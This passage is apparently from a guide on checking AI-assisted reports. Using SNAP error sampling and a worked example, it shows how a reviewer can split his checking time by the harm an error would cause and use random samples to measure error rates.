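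Checking a report to correct it is a different job from sampling it to measure the error rate. The US food-assistance programme SNAP does both. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households, and auditors reinterview them to estimate how much money the state paid out wrongly. Some states also review applications before paying, and for these reviews they want the cases most likely to be wrong.

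Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated this second kind of review in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. In the simulation, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags that point to specific discrepancies. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file and can't detect a job the applicant never mentioned. Only the random sample, with its interviews, would show how often applicants leave out a job.

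For the market report, the automated checks leave 17 flagged citations and 31 uncertified figures, which all go to Dvořák. The other 43 citations and 9 figures passed, but roughly 5% of them are probably wrong. How much to check them depends on how much harm an error would do. Osei knows which claims the client's decision depends on, so he should sort the citations and figures by potential harm before he sees which ones passed.

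The model gives a rough checking time for each group. With the exact passage on the page, assume that $\kappa$ is 1 minute and $R$ is 10 minutes. The costs and group sizes below are invented:

| Passed items | Number | Cost of an error (minutes) | Best checking time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's decision depends on it | 8 | 6,000 | 5.7 |
| It supports a chapter's argument | 14 | 120 | 1.7 |
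| Background | 30 | 20 | 0 |

By this calculation, nobody should check the background claims. But the calculation uses an error rate of 5%, and the firm only knows that rate if someone keeps measuring it. Dvořák therefore also checks ten background items chosen at random. The full plan looks like this:

| Items | Who checks | Dvořák's time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 17 flagged citations | Dvořák, all | 34 |
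| 31 uncertified figures | Dvořák, all | 186 |
| 8 passed items that the decision depends on | Dvořák and a second person, separately | 48 |
| 14 passed items that support an argument | Dvořák, all | 28 |
| 30 passed background items | Dvořák, 10 at random | 20 |

This plan takes Dvořák about five and a quarter hours, compared with almost 17 hours for checking all 100 items without the software and the review page. It leaves 20 background items unread, with about one error among them. It doesn't cover omissions, which Osei still has to check for.

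At a 5% error rate, the ten random items will contain no error in 60% of reports. If Dvořák finds an error, he should check the other 20, which takes another 40 minutes. Only the first ten count towards the measured rate, because otherwise reports with errors would contribute more items than clean ones. After 12 reports he will have checked 120 random items. If 6 were wrong, the error rate for passed background items is 5%, with an interval of about 2% to 11%.

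The firm also needs to know which errors Dvořák himself misses. Once a quarter, it could pick a delivered report at random and have someone who didn't work on it audit it in full. The audit takes two or three days, and the firm has to tell the client about any serious errors. That is unpleasant, but without the audit a journalist might find them instead.

At this pace, Dvořák can check about seven reports a week if he does nothing else. If agents let the firm draft fifteen, he will probably start approving claims without reading them properly, much as a larger share of the developers' approvals came without comment. Brady should base the number of reports the firm promises on the hours available for checking.

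If Dvořák has only four hours for this report, Brady can fit the plan into that time by deleting 13 uncertified figures that the client doesn't need. Uncertified figures take six minutes each to check and account for more than half of the planned time. Cutting the random sample instead would save only 20 minutes and remove the only check on the claims it is drawn from.
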